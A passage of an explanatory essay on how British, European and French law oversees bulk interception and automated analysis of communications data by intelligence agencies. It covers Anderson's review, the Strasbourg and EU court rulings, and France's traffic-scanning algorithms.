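The agencies have also never applied to modify an operational purpose. IPCO suggested that this may be because some descriptions are too general, or because the agencies need broad wording to respond quickly to a crisis. Both could be true, since wording broad enough to cover an unforeseen crisis will also cover many other situations.

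The list therefore does little to limit a warrant, because a judge cannot use the purposes to tell a narrow application from a wide one if nearly every warrant names them all. The purposes can still limit individual searches, because an analyst has to choose one and an inspector can later ask whether the search served it. Almost any list would let an inspector fault an analyst for looking up a former girlfriend, but a vague purpose makes it much harder to fault a speculative search for suspicious-looking strangers.

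IPCO had been discussing with the government whether the list for bulk interception could be more specific. IPCO planned to finish its investigation in 2025 and give its conclusions in its next annual report, which came out on 29 October 2026. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) covered that report's findings on lost equipment and mistaken identifications but did not mention operational purposes.

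### Anderson's review of the bulk powers

The Act's safeguards matter less if the agencies do not need the powers. While the bill was in Parliament, the Labour opposition pressed for an independent assessment, and the government asked Anderson to examine the operational case for each bulk power. His *Report of the Bulk Powers Review* appeared in August 2016.

Anderson's three colleagues all had security clearance. One was a barrister who had challenged secret evidence in court, one a computer scientist who had worked at GCHQ, and one a former head of intelligence at the National Crime Agency. They checked the agencies' 60 or so case studies against internal documents, and asked in each case what the bulk power had contributed and whether another method could have achieved the same result.

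Anderson concluded that bulk interception was vital to GCHQ's work on terrorism, cyber-defence, child sexual exploitation, organised crime and military operations, and that no combination of alternatives, including targeted interception and human informants, could replace it. He found that bulk acquisition had helped significantly to disrupt terrorist operations and had almost certainly saved lives. He also found that the case for bulk personal datasets was proven. Where alternatives to the bulk powers existed, they were often slower, more dangerous, more labour-intensive or even more intrusive.

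Anderson gave bulk hacking weaker support. The agencies had not yet used the power in the form the bill proposed, so he had no past successes to examine and reasoned instead from targeted hacking and plausible future needs, such as dealing with the spread of encryption. He found a distinct but "not yet proven" operational case for the power and said its use would need especially rigorous scrutiny. Parliament still granted it, and in December 2018 Ben Wallace, then the security minister, told the Intelligence and Security Committee that GCHQ would use bulk warrants for a larger share of its overseas hacking than it had expected.

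### What case studies can prove

In 2016, the government published its own operational case for the powers, with short examples. In one, analysts searching bulk data in 2014 discovered a previously unknown man abroad who was in contact with Islamic State-linked extremists in Syria. They later found that he had travelled to a European country. The agencies passed this on, and the authorities there disrupted a planned attack and seized several homemade bombs.

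If the account is accurate, bulk interception made an important contribution. The public version also mentions separate intelligence that the man was planning an attack, so readers cannot tell whether the authorities would have caught him anyway. Anderson's team could examine the material behind such summaries, which is the review's main value.

Independent reviewers of secret case studies sometimes disagree with the agencies. US officials said the bulk collection of Americans' phone records had helped to foil terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, examined the classified evidence and reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counter-terrorism investigation. Anderson could have reached the same conclusion about a British power, and he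 did withhold full approval from bulk hacking.

But the agencies supplied the cases and had every reason to put forward their best. Sixty successes would look the same whether analysts had run 600 searches or six million, so the cases are good evidence that the powers sometimes work, but not of how often they fail. A collection of successful operations would also leave out failures like the one Martin reported from IPCO's latest annual report, in which an unreliable GCHQ method of target discovery contributed to five stops of innocent people at ports or airports.

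Necessity is harder to prove than usefulness because it depends on what would have happened without the power. The officials best placed to judge that use the power themselves and have built their working methods around it. Anderson's team tested what they said against documents from the time, but those documents record what the agencies did and contain little about what they could have done with the same money and staff.

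Many successes also come from searches for a known email address or phone number. These successes support storing past traffic, but they do not show that GCHQ needs to search it for unknown people by their patterns of behaviour. A stronger study would have taken a random sample of each kind of search, counted the useful results and false leads, and followed both to their outcomes. An outside team with Anderson's access could do this without publishing secrets.

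Liberty, the London civil liberties group, complained that former agency staff on the panel were in effect assessing their own work. Their expertise also allowed the team to question technical claims, so the criticism shows a risk of bias rather than a mistake. Outsiders cannot settle the matter. Anderson explained in his 2023 review that he had decided against writing a secret annex, both then and in 2016, because his intended readers could not have seen it. The public therefore has his conclusions and a brief account of the evidence, and must decide how far to trust his judgement.

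### Liberty's challenges in the British courts

Anderson had left others to decide whether the powers were proportionate, and Liberty took that question to court in 2017, relying on both EU law and the European Convention on Human Rights. Its most successful challenge was to the rules on who could authorise access to communications data.

| Judgment | What the court decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|
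| High Court, April 2018 | Police and other bodies could not lawfully obtain retained communications data in criminal cases without independent approval, or for minor crimes | The government created an independent office to approve requests and set a serious-crime threshold |
| High Court, July 2019 | The bulk powers were compatible with the Convention | Nothing |
| High Court, June 2022 | The intelligence agencies also needed independent approval for targeted requests made only to fight serious crime | The agencies could no longer authorise these requests themselves |
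| Court of Appeal, August 2023 | Most of Liberty's appeal failed, but the Act protected journalists' confidential material too weakly | A judicial commissioner must approve searches of intercepted or hacked bulk material that aim to identify such material or its sources |

The 2019 judgment was the most important for the bulk powers. Liberty argued that they let the state collect far too much information about people who had done nothing wrong. The judges found the safeguards sufficient when taken together. These included the double lock, the limits on examination, IPCO's inspections and the right to complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. During the case it emerged that MI5 had seriously mishandled some of the data it held. The judges did not accept that this made the Act itself incompatible with the Convention, because a law can have adequate safeguards even if an agency fails to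 follow them.

Liberty's victories did not end any of the bulk powers, but they were worthwhile because they added approvals for particular searches and requests. A police force that once approved its own requests for a suspect's phone records now needs approval from someone outside the force, except in urgent cases.

### The Act after ten years

On 10 November 2026, the security minister Dan Jarvis defended the Act at a conference IPCO hosted in London. He summed up the standard authorities must meet as "Necessary. Proportionate. And lawful", according to EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026). He recalled the controversy in Parliament over the bulk powers and described the Act as a way to equip the police and the agencies while keeping the public's confidence.

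His main figure was more than 350,000 authorised requests for targeted communications data in 2025. IPCO's annual report gives 346,998 authorisations, and EconoTimes could not establish how the two totals relate. About 29% of IPCO's total were linked to drug offences, although one authorisation can count under several types of crime. These numbers show how much everyday policing relies on phone and internet records, many of which companies may keep only because of a retention notice. They don't measure whether GCHQ's bulk warrants are necessary or how accurate its searches are.

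One aim of the Act was to make the powers clear, but the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) describes the legislation as a "complex patchwork" that is hard to apply to real operations and to oversee. For example, IPCO staff and the Home Office have had to debate whether an electronic payment creates communications data, which affects how the police may obtain financial records.

Jarvis accepted that the legal framework needs continued review as artificial intelligence develops. A week earlier, Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* had argued that the Act already has serious gaps in how it regulates the agencies' use of AI. Anderson had concluded in 2023 that changes in technology and in the threats facing Britain would probably require replacing the whole Act for the 2030s.

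## European rulings on bulk interception

On 25 May 2021, the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights, the 17-judge panel that hears the court's most important cases, decided two challenges to bulk interception. *Big Brother Watch* concerned Britain's section 8(4) warrants, which covered cable tapping under programmes such as Tempora. Parliament had already replaced the law behind them. *Centrum för rättvisa v. Sweden* (2021) concerned Sweden's signals intelligence agency, the FRA, and was brought by a Stockholm foundation that takes on human rights cases. The court ruled against both governments but held that Article 8 does not prohibit bulk interception, so the argument since then has been about safeguards.

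The British judgment covers the law as it stood on 7 November 2017 (Milford, 2021). It does not rule on the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, although the court's requirements apply to any state that intercepts in bulk.

### Four stages of intrusion

Agencies work in different ways and keep most details secret, so the European Court of Human Rights used a simplified model with four stages, which may overlap in practice.

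1. The agency intercepts communications and the data around them, and stores them at least briefly. Software may discard some immediately.
2. Software searches what is left. It may look for a "strong selector", such as one person's email address, or run a more complex query.
3. An analyst examines the results. This is the first time a human sees the material.
4. The agency keeps and uses what it has found. It may write a report, or pass the material to another agency at home or abroad.

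Article 8 applies at every stage, and both the intrusion and the need for safeguards grow from one to the next.

The Information Law and Policy Centre, in *Not So Grand* (2021), criticised the majority for no longer treating access to data as a separate interference with privacy. A sliding scale does make it harder to tell where one intrusion ends and another begins. The judges partly made up for this by requiring the authorities to assess necessity and proportionality again at each stage.

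### Eight criteria and end-to-end safeguards

The court had previously judged bulk interception by the six points it used for phone taps. Two of these, the offences that justify a tap and the categories of people liable to it, made little sense for an agency looking for threats it did not yet know about. The judges also declined to require reasonable suspicion. They drew up a longer list of matters that national law must clearly define:

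1. the grounds for authorising bulk interception
2. the circumstances in which an agency may intercept someone's communications
3. the procedure for authorisation
4. the procedures for selecting, examining and using the material
5. the precautions for passing it to others
6. the limits on how long interception and storage last, and the rules on deletion
7. how an independent authority supervises all this, and what it can do about breaches
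8. how an independent body reviews compliance afterwards, and what it can do about breaches

A state could define all eight clearly and still have bad rules, so the judges also required "end-to-end safeguards", which set some minimum standards for what the rules must contain. Somebody independent of the government, though not necessarily a judge, must approve the operation at the outset, knowing its purpose and which cables or routes the agency is likely to tap. An independent supervisor must be able to check every later step, and the agency must keep records detailed enough to make that possible.

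Anyone who suspects interception must also have somewhere to complain. The judges did not require agencies to notify people, because national security exceptions would often make such a duty useless and an agency may not know where a foreign target lives. If people are not notified, the complaints body must be independent, hear both sides as far as secrecy allows, give reasons, and have the power to stop unlawful interception and order the agency to destroy the material.

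Selectors caused the most difficulty. The British and Dutch governments argued that having to justify them in warrant applications would seriously weaken bulk interception. The judges accepted that an agency might be unable to list every selector in advance, but said the application must at least identify the types it will use. They also said that if a selector is linked to an identifiable person, the agency must record why it is necessary and proportionate, and someone, who may work for the same agency, must separately check that reasoning before the search runs.

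The same safeguards apply to communications data, though the detailed rules may differ. The court assesses each country's system as a whole, so a strong safeguard can make up for a weak one.

### Where Britain and Sweden fell short

The judges unanimously found three "fundamental deficiencies" in the British system. Ministers approved the warrants, with no independent body involved. Warrant applications did not identify the categories of selectors, and an analyst could search for a particular person's email address without anyone else checking the reasons first. The analyst chose a justification from a drop-down menu, typed an explanation and ran the search, which an inspector might look at later.

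The certificates that accompanied the warrants were supposed to limit what analysts could examine, but the judges thought descriptions such as "material providing intelligence on terrorism" were too general to restrict much.

The judges praised other parts of the system. The commissioner who supervised interception had inspected 970 warrants in 2016, and the Investigatory Powers Tribunal offered a "robust" remedy to anyone who suspected their communications had been intercepted. But the judges found that neither could make up for the missing checks at the start.

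The judges were more lenient about communications data. The government disclosed that analysts might run many thousands of searches a week on people known or believed to be in the UK, without the ministerial approval they would have needed to search the content. It also kept unselected data for up to several months, because finding unknown threats meant piecing together small items of information. The judges accepted both practices, though they said the public rules should state the storage periods. This leniency is hard to reconcile with their own view that such data can be as revealing as content, particularly in bulk.

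The court also found a violation in the rules for obtaining communications data from companies, and a violation of Article 10 because the law protected journalists' confidential material too weakly. It voted 12 to 5 to uphold the rules for requesting intelligence from foreign governments, according to its press release, *UK surveillance regime* (2021).

Sweden already had many of the safeguards that Britain lacked. A special tribunal, the Foreign Intelligence Court, must approve each FRA mission. It sees which cables and which selectors, or categories of selectors, the agency wants to use, and a lawyer or judge attends to argue for privacy in general. The FRA may use a selector directly tied to a person only if doing so is of "exceptional importance". It may not intercept messages between people in Sweden, and must destroy any it collects by mistake.

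A smaller panel of Strasbourg judges had unanimously approved this system in 2018. The Grand Chamber disagreed by 15 votes to 2, and identified three shortcomings:

- No clear rule required the FRA to delete material without personal data, such as some company correspondence, once it was no longer useful.
- No law required the agency to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad, or to check that the recipient would protect it.
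- People had no effective way to have their complaints reviewed.

The complaints went to the Foreign Intelligence Inspectorate, which also supervised the FRA and so might have to investigate its own work. It told complainants only that it had carried out an investigation. Between 2009 and 2018 it made 141 checks at the request of individuals, and none found improper collection. The FRA may have behaved well, but the complainants could not judge this because they were given no reasons.

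| Safeguard | Britain under section 8(4) | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Independent approval before interception | No, a minister decided | Yes, a court decides |
| Categories of selectors in the application | No | Yes |
| Check before a search for a named person | No | The court applies a strict test, but its practice is secret |
| Duty to protect material sent abroad | Yes | No |
| Complaints body that gives reasons | Yes | No |

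*The position the judges examined in 2021.*

Britain checked too little before searches began, while Sweden did too little to review them afterwards. The judges cited the British tribunal as evidence that a state can properly review secret surveillance without revealing its secrets.

Britain's 2016 Act has since introduced independent approval through the double lock. It is less clear that the Act's operational purposes answer the criticism about selectors, because they state why an analyst may search but not the kind of search, which a category of selector would describe. A commissioner who knows only that GCHQ wants to prevent terrorism cannot tell whether it will look up 200 phone numbers or search for anyone whose calls fit a pattern.

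### Judges who would have gone further

Three of the judges, Lemmens, Vehabović and Bošnjak, agreed that Britain had breached Article 8 but thought the new test was too weak. They considered the first stage, when the state takes possession of millions of people's messages, a serious intrusion. The majority had treated it as minor without finding out how the software chose what to discard.

They also objected to assessing each system as a whole, arguing that a minimum safeguard is no longer a minimum if something else can compensate for its absence. The point is sound, although in these two cases the majority did not accept that good supervision or authorisation excused the gaps.

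The three judges' most practical proposal was to require a judge's approval for each search for an identified person. The agency would have to show an objective observer that the person might be involved in a specific threat to national security, or in contact with someone who was. This would give an outsider a say before analysts opened a particular person's messages, though software could still search for patterns to discover new targets. Approving each search would be slow and expensive because the agencies use so many selectors, and the three judges accepted that emergencies might need a different procedure.

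Judge Pinto de Albuquerque criticised the evidence because the government had not said how many selectors or cables GCHQ used, and the court had not insisted on finding out. He summed up the government's case as "trust us". He also pointed out that 23 European states prohibit untargeted bulk interception, explicitly or implicitly, while only seven operate it: Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden, Switzerland and the UK.

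The majority called bulk interception vitally important, relying partly on Anderson's 2016 review. The court's view that bulk interception is necessary therefore rests to some extent on the agencies' own case studies.

The *Joint Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Lemmens, Vehabović, Ranzoni and Bošnjak* (2021) disagreed with the majority's approval of the British rules on intelligence from foreign governments. These rules matter because an agency that can ask an ally for intercepted messages has less need to intercept them itself.

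### People outside the country

Bulk interception is aimed mainly at foreigners, and until 2023 it was unclear whether those living abroad could rely on the Convention. Joshua Wieder, an American in Florida, and Claudio Guarnieri, an Italian in Berlin, believed that British agencies might have intercepted their communications. The Investigatory Powers Tribunal rejected their complaints. According to Lexxion's *ECtHR Rules on UK Intelligence Services’ Surveillance*, it held that Britain owed no duty under Article 8 to people outside the country merely because their messages passed through it.

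The Strasbourg court disagreed unanimously in *Wieder and Guarnieri v. the United Kingdom* (2023). It reasoned that the interference happened in Britain, where the agencies intercepted, searched and used the messages. If the police search a flat in London while its owner is in Spain, the search still takes place in London. According to PILA's *European Court of Human Rights rules that the United Kingdom’s bulk interception* (2023), Britain had accepted that it would be in breach if the court had jurisdiction, so the applicants won. The court awarded them no compensation for the intrusion because it considered the finding of a breach sufficient.

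The judgment lets people anywhere in the world challenge interception carried out in the UK. How it applies to hacking is less clear, since an officer in Cheltenham may be taking data from a phone in Berlin. It also does not rule out different levels of protection, and the 2016 Act still has stricter rules for reading the messages of people in the British Islands.

### Germany and the Netherlands

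Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had gone further in one respect. On 19 May 2020, in a case brought by journalists and Reporters Without Borders, it ruled that the foreign intelligence service, the BND, must respect the privacy of communications and press freedom of foreigners abroad. The German constitution binds the country's authorities wherever they act. The court accepted bulk interception in principle but found that the law had too few limits and too little independent control.

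Germany's parliament rewrote the BND's powers in a law that took effect in January 2022. A new Independent Control Council, which includes a panel of senior judges, must approve bulk interception in advance. The law's cap on collection, 30% of the capacity of all the world's telecommunications networks, is so high that it barely limits the BND.

A separate law covers traffic between Germany and other countries. In October 2024 the Constitutional Court found its provisions on cyber threats partly unconstitutional, among other reasons because they did not ensure that the BND filtered out purely domestic messages and because independent oversight was too weak. The court let them remain in force, with restrictions, until the end of 2026 at the latest.

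An intelligence act passed in 2017 gave Dutch agencies the power to intercept cable traffic in bulk. In an advisory referendum the following March, 49.4% of voters opposed the act and 46.5% supported it. The government kept the act but promised to make interception as targeted as possible. Under the act, a minister authorises an operation, which can go ahead only if an independent review board then finds the authorisation lawful.

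The agencies complained that this was too rigid for tracking hackers who keep changing their equipment. Since July 2024 a temporary act, due to last four years, has loosened the procedure for investigating countries with offensive cyber programmes. It moves some of the checking from the review board to a supervisory committee, which can order an ongoing operation to stop.

This follows the Dutch government's argument in the Swedish case that checking selectors afterwards was enough protection. Supervision during an operation can catch problems that nobody could have foreseen at the application stage. But it can come too late for people whose messages analysts have already read, so the Strasbourg judges also wanted independent approval at the start.

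### Applying the criteria to models that rank people

The judges wrote their criteria for analysts who type in selectors. Suppose instead that an agency trains a model on the calling patterns of known people smugglers. The model scores every phone number that appears on a tapped cable, and analysts investigate the 200 with the highest scores.

Article 8 already covers storage and automated searching, so it clearly covers the scoring too, even for people whom no analyst looks at. The government's defence that staff read very little of the material is weaker here because the model scores everyone.

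The court's reasoning about authorisation also applies to ranking models. It wanted an independent body to know the types of selectors because they determine which messages analysts can examine. A ranking model also determines this, so the application should describe what the model looks for and what data it uses. It is unclear how much detail would be enough. "Calling patterns associated with people smuggling" could describe a careful model or a useless one. In the Swedish judgment, the court acknowledged that a court may struggle to assess proportionality when an agency submits thousands of selectors or technical combinations of numbers and letters. Assessing a modern model would be even harder, because its internal settings cannot be read as a list of search terms.

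The extra protection for identifiable people is poorly suited to the smuggling model. Under the criteria, an analyst needs internal approval before entering a known person's email address, but the model identifies people without anyone entering a name. If an analyst then uses one of the 200 numbers as a selector, the protection applies, though by that point the software has already singled the person out. A state that took the court's reasoning seriously would require a separate check before anyone acted on the ranking, although the criteria do not explicitly say so.

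Such a check would require a reason that an inspector can examine. If an analyst explains that a number belongs to a suspect's brother, the inspector can test whether that is true. "The model ranked this number fourteenth" is not that kind of explanation, but it may still be good evidence if the agency knows how often people ranked that high turn out to be smugglers.

Neither the eight criteria nor the earlier six require the agency to know a model's error rate. The eight include no duty to test a model before use or to find out whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others, so judges may have no error rate to weigh.

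It is also not certain that a person must look at the material before the agency acts. Under the old British rules, an intelligence report could use a message or communications data only if an analyst had viewed it. The judges noted this approvingly among the safeguards, but did not make it a general requirement. They said safeguards must be strongest when information about a particular person is analysed or when an analyst examines the content of messages. A lawyer could argue that the first case includes a profile compiled entirely by software. But the four-stage scheme places human examination after automated searching, which suggests that the judges had analysis by a person in mind.

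Swedish law lets the FRA intercept signals to develop its technology, outside its usual list of intelligence purposes. The judges considered this a very minor intrusion because the agency collected the signals to study how they travelled, not to produce intelligence. Training a model on intercepted calls could also be called development, but its whole purpose would be to produce intelligence later. The rules on deletion cover the calls themselves but do not settle whether the agency may keep a model trained on them after the calls are deleted.

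The German Constitutional Court came closer to these questions in 2020, when it said that legislation might need to regulate the use of algorithms, in particular so that independent overseers could understand how they worked. Such regulation would also help with complaints. A tribunal investigating a selector-based search can check whether the complainant's phone number was among the selectors. If an automated system ranked people instead, the tribunal may find no selector for her, and would need to know which model scored her, what data it used, and what the analysts did with the result.

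## France's traffic-scanning algorithms and the EU court's limits on automated analysis

France's intelligence act of 24 July 2015 lets the state run automated searches over the traffic of phone and internet companies to pick out people nobody has named in advance. The technique, known in France as "the algorithm", looks for behaviour that may be a faint sign of a threat. The French oversight commission, the CNCTR, describes it as an exception to the principle that surveillance targets individuals. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice examined the technique and set conditions for it.

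### From a pattern to a name

Suppose the French domestic intelligence service suspects that members of terrorist cells buy phones in pairs, use them only to call each other and throw them away within a week. It wants to find every such pair in the country. *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (Jourda, 2026), a report for the French Senate, explains the procedure for this kind of search, and *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026) contains the current rules.

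1. The service designs the algorithm with the GIC, an office under the prime minister that handles surveillance requests. In practice the CNCTR takes part as well. The work takes about 18 months.
2. The service asks the prime minister for authorisation. The CNCTR, whose nine members are parliamentarians, judges and a telecoms specialist, has 30 days to give its opinion, or 45 if the algorithm will use full web addresses.
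3. The GIC runs the algorithm on the companies' traffic. The service cannot see the data, and the GIC must immediately destroy whatever the algorithm does not flag.
4. If two phones fit the pattern, the service still does not know whose they are. It makes a second request, the CNCTR gives a second opinion, and the prime minister or a delegate decides whether the GIC may identify the users.
5. The service has 60 days to work on the data about those people before it must be destroyed.

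The prime minister may disregard the CNCTR's advice, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, must then rule before the algorithm can start. The same applies if the CNCTR misses its deadline. The first authorisation lasts two months, and renewals last four.

Unlike GCHQ's system, this arrangement separates the agency that wants the results from the office that runs the search. The GIC answers to the prime minister, though, so it is independent of the intelligence services but not of the government.

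According to Jourda, the second request mainly serves to control the number of flags and to stop a faulty algorithm from exposing large amounts of data. It also looks like a human check on the software's work, but an official looking at two anonymous phones can confirm only that they fit the pattern, not whether their owners are plotting an attack or having an affair. Only the service can find that out, after it has identified them.

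### Eight algorithms in nine years

The Délégation parlementaire au renseignement (2026), a committee of French parliamentarians with access to secret material, counted eight algorithms put into service since 2017. Six were still running in May 2026, and two of the eight dated from 2025. The committee blamed the slow pace on the design time and the staff each algorithm needs.

It found the results uneven, since some algorithms had not yet produced what the services expected, but thought it too early to draw firm conclusions. That is weak evidence of accuracy for a technique in its ninth year of use. Better evidence probably exists, because each time a service asks to renew an authorisation, it must report how many flags the algorithm produced and analyse how relevant they were. An outsider would need those figures to work out what share of flags are right, but the public cannot check them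 against the data as the CNCTR can.

The committee also rejected two common descriptions of the technique, "black box" and "mass surveillance". It had seen the parameters of some algorithms and said the first was wrong because officials choose narrow criteria based on the services' experience. It rejected the second on the grounds that the services do not build a lasting database on the population or learn what large numbers of identifiable people are doing. Anderson made much the same argument about the British powers.

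### How the power grew

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | Parliament allows algorithms on a trial basis, against terrorism only |
| July 2021 | Parliament makes the power permanent and lets algorithms use full web addresses |
| July 2024 | Parliament adds threats to national defence and foreign interference, until July 2028 |
| June 2025 | The Constitutional Council blocks an extension to organised crime and strikes out the use of web addresses |
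| August 2026 | A new law restores web addresses, with conditions, and adds organised crime |

The 2025 dispute began with a bill on drug trafficking, whose Article 15 would have let algorithms look for signs of serious organised crime. In *Contribution extérieure*, Levain (2025) argued against the bill to the Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, on behalf of the digital rights association La Quadrature du Net.

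The deciding issue was how to classify web addresses. The CNCTR calls a full address "mixed" data because part of it directs the connection and part may reveal what the person read. The address of a search results page, for instance, often contains the search terms. GCHQ had dealt with this by treating only the site's name as metadata. The French services say that splitting addresses this way is technically unworkable and would make the addresses largely useless for detection.

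On 12 June 2025 the Council ruled that the bill did not strike a fair balance with privacy. It would have let software analyse such revealing data across all network traffic, with no legal condition on the kind of data the addresses disclosed. Because the bill amended an existing article, the Council could also examine the 2021 rules, which it had never reviewed. It struck out the use of web addresses from those rules too, including against terrorism. *Loi no 2025-532 du 13 juin 2025* (2025), the drug-trafficking law, followed a day later.

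According to the Council's official commentary, the ruling did not permanently ban the use of web addresses. But Parliament had to define the permitted data in the statute itself and could not rely on the CNCTR's supervision instead, even though the watchdog had full access to the system.

The 2026 law accordingly allows a full address only if it is strictly necessary and falls into one of three categories:

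- It leads to material connected with the threat, such as a terrorist group's website.
- It leads to something that there is serious reason to think people are using for the threat. Jourda's example is a search-engine query containing revealing keywords.
- It has technical characteristics likely to reveal a threat, such as the traces of a known method of cyberattack.

*Amendement n°CL21*, by Iordanoff, Amirshahi and colleagues, would have deleted the third category as too broad, but it failed. Their objection has some force, because the wording defines suspicious addresses as those that could reveal something suspicious. The second category may matter more for ordinary people, because journalists, students and frightened neighbours also type alarming words into search engines, and they far outnumber terrorists.

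The Constitutional Council ruled on the bill on 6 August 2026, and the article on algorithms is part of the law promulgated ten days later. It covers terrorism, foreign interference, threats to national defence, and organised trafficking in drugs, weapons and explosives, along with laundering the proceeds. On 1 July 2029 the power will again be limited to terrorism unless Parliament extends the wider uses. The government must report on how those uses have worked by January 2029. The law also requires an earlier report, on foreign interference and defence, before 1 July 2026. That deadline, which the drafters carried over from the 2024 act, passed about six weeks before the law was promulgated.

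Changes to an existing algorithm get less scrutiny than a new algorithm does. The National Assembly wanted a substantially altered algorithm to go through the full procedure again. The Senate removed that rule because it feared confusion and wanted to keep minor adjustments quick. It also gave the CNCTR seven days to consider any renewal. The final law keeps the seven-day period and entitles the CNCTR to know about every change, but it does not define how much an algorithm can change before it counts as a new one.

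### The EU court on data retention

The French algorithm came before the EU Court of Justice as part of a longer dispute over whether states may make companies keep everybody's communications data. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), the court struck down the EU directive that required companies to store this data for six months to two years. *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016) combined a Swedish phone company's case with a challenge to Britain's emergency law of 2014. The judges ruled that states could not impose general retention to fight crime, even serious crime. States could order companies to keep data on particular groups or places linked to serious crime, but a court or independent body had to approve access in advance, except in urgent cases.

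On 6 October 2020 the court extended this reasoning to national security. *Privacy International* concerned British ministers' secret section 94 directions to phone companies. The British government argued that national security lay outside EU law, but the judges held that EU law applies when a state requires a company to hand over data, and that it forbids general and indiscriminate transfers to intelligence agencies. These rulings do not cover an agency that taps a cable with its own equipment without requiring anything of a company.

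*La Quadrature du Net*, decided the same day on French and Belgian laws, allowed an exception. A state may order companies to keep everyone's data for a limited time if it faces a serious and genuine threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. A court or an independent body whose decisions are binding must be able to review the order. The judges have since relaxed the rules on IP addresses. In 2024 they allowed France to use these addresses against online copyright infringement if companies store them separately from other data.

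### The conditions for automated analysis

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the court assessed the algorithm separately from data retention. It considered the algorithm a particularly serious interference because such software checks the data of everyone who uses the network, including people without even a remote link to terrorism. The court judged the intrusion by how many people's data the software examines, whereas the French parliamentarians had judged it by how much the intelligence services learn about identifiable people. By the court's measure, discarding the unflagged data reduces the intrusion but does not remove it.

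The court allowed automated analysis under these conditions:

- **Threat.** The state must face the same kind of serious threat to national security that would justify general retention, and may run the analysis only for a strictly limited period.
- **Review.** A court or independent body with binding powers must be able to check that the threat exists and that the authorities are observing the safeguards.
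- **Criteria.** The models and criteria must exist in advance. They must be specific and reliable enough to lead to people who might reasonably be suspected of terrorism, and must not discriminate. Religion, ethnic origin, political opinion or health cannot count as suspicious in itself.
- **Human re-examination.** Some flags will be wrong, so a person must examine each one individually before the authorities take any measure against someone, such as tracking a phone in real time.
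- **Upkeep.** The authorities must regularly check that the criteria and databases are still reliable and up to date.
- **Information.** They must publish general information about the analysis. If they identify someone for closer study, they must tell that person once it no longer endangers their work.

GCHQ's experiment with people who listened to Quran recitations would fail the third condition, since GCHQ started from their religious practice and had no other reason to suspect them. The conditions also come closer than Strasbourg's criteria to requiring that the tool work. But they set no numerical threshold for "reliable", so a state could decide that its criteria were reliable without publishing, or perhaps even measuring, how often they flagged the wrong person.

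The new French law fits some of these conditions badly. In *G.D. v Commissioner of An Garda Síochána*, a 2022 case about an Irish murder investigation, the EU court held that even particularly serious crime is not equivalent to a threat to national security. France now uses the technique against drug trafficking, so the government would have to explain to the court why trafficking threatens the state itself. One speaker in the law committee of the Assemblée nationale called the traffickers a systemic threat to the rule of law, which may be the argument the government would need. The Constitutional Council's approval does not settle whether the law complies with EU law, because the Council tests laws against the French constitution and generally leaves EU law to other courts.

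The article on algorithms also does not require a service to tell people that it has identified them. Someone who suspects surveillance can complain to the CNCTR and then to a special panel of the Conseil d'État, whose judges can see secret files and order the destruction of data. If the judges find nothing unlawful, they neither confirm nor deny that any surveillance took place, so the complainant cannot know whether an algorithm flagged her by mistake or never flagged her.

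### The Conseil d'État's answer in 2021

The EU court had interpreted EU law and left the Conseil d'État to apply it. The French government made the unusual argument that the EU court had exceeded its powers and that French judges should disregard its ruling. On 21 April 2021, in *French Data Network*, the Conseil d'État declined to disregard the ruling, but it reserved the right to set EU law aside if applying it would leave the French constitution's security requirements without effective protection.

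The French court then read the EU ruling in a way that preserved most of the French system. The judges accepted that France faced a serious threat to national security, so companies could go on storing everyone's data, provided the government regularly reassessed the threat. Police investigating serious crime could ask companies to preserve and hand over some of this data, even though the legal reason for storing it was national security. From October 2021 the prime minister ordered retention for a year at a time, and has repeatedly renewed it. The EU court designed this exception for a temporary threat, but the government can keep renewing it for as long as the threat lasts.

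The Conseil d'État found the law on algorithms defective because the CNCTR's opinions did not bind the prime minister, while the EU court required a binding independent check. The government pointed out that no prime minister had ever overridden an unfavourable opinion on access to communications data, but the judges still gave it six months to change the law. Parliament responded that July with the rule that sends a disputed authorisation to the Conseil d'État before it can take effect, and the 2026 law rules out the urgency exception for running an algorithm. A prime minister now needs the Conseil d'État's approval to start an algorithm over the CNCTR's objection, which is the biggest change to French practice to come from the EU court's ruling.

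### Checking airline passengers

Two years later the EU court examined a much larger system of automated analysis. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send each EU country's passenger information unit the booking records of people flying between that country and countries outside the EU. The records include names, routes, payment details, luggage and travel companions. Software compares them with police databases and with criteria for spotting suspects unknown to the police. A criterion might combine a ticket bought in cash the day before departure, a roundabout route and one small bag for a three-week stay. An officer reviews each match and decides whether to pass it to the police or customs.

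A Belgian human rights group challenged the system. In *Ligue des droits humains*, decided on 21 June 2022, the court upheld the directive, but only by reading it much more narrowly than many governments had. States may use the data only against terrorism and serious crime with an objective link to air travel. They may collect it on every flight within the EU only if they face a genuine terrorist threat. After six months they must delete the records of passengers who have given no sign of posing a risk, although the directive sets a period of five years.

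The judges had figures on errors, which courts rarely have in surveillance cases. In 2018 and 2019, human reviewers rejected at least five out of every six automated matches. According to the European Commission's 2020 review of the directive, the software picked out 0.59% of passengers in 2019, and the units referred 0.11% to the authorities. On an aircraft carrying 180 people, that means about one match per flight and one referral every five flights.

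Five in six matches were wrong, but the false positive rate was well under 1% of passengers. The five-in-six figure combines people who merely shared a name or a document detail with someone on a police list and people who fitted a suspicious pattern. The remaining sixth are not necessarily criminals, since a match that survives an officer's review is only a reason to look further. The figures do not show how many smugglers and terrorists the system missed.

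The court did not find this error rate unlawful, but treated it as the reason human review must be thorough. With five in six matches wrong, an officer who approved every match would be wrong most of the time. Governments must give reviewing officers clear, objective criteria so that two officers would handle the same match alike. The criteria for flagging passengers must take account of facts that point to innocence as well as guilt. Officers must keep records so that others can check their decisions, and must not refer a passenger if they find no reasonable grounds for suspicion in their own review.

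### Machine learning or unexplained criteria?

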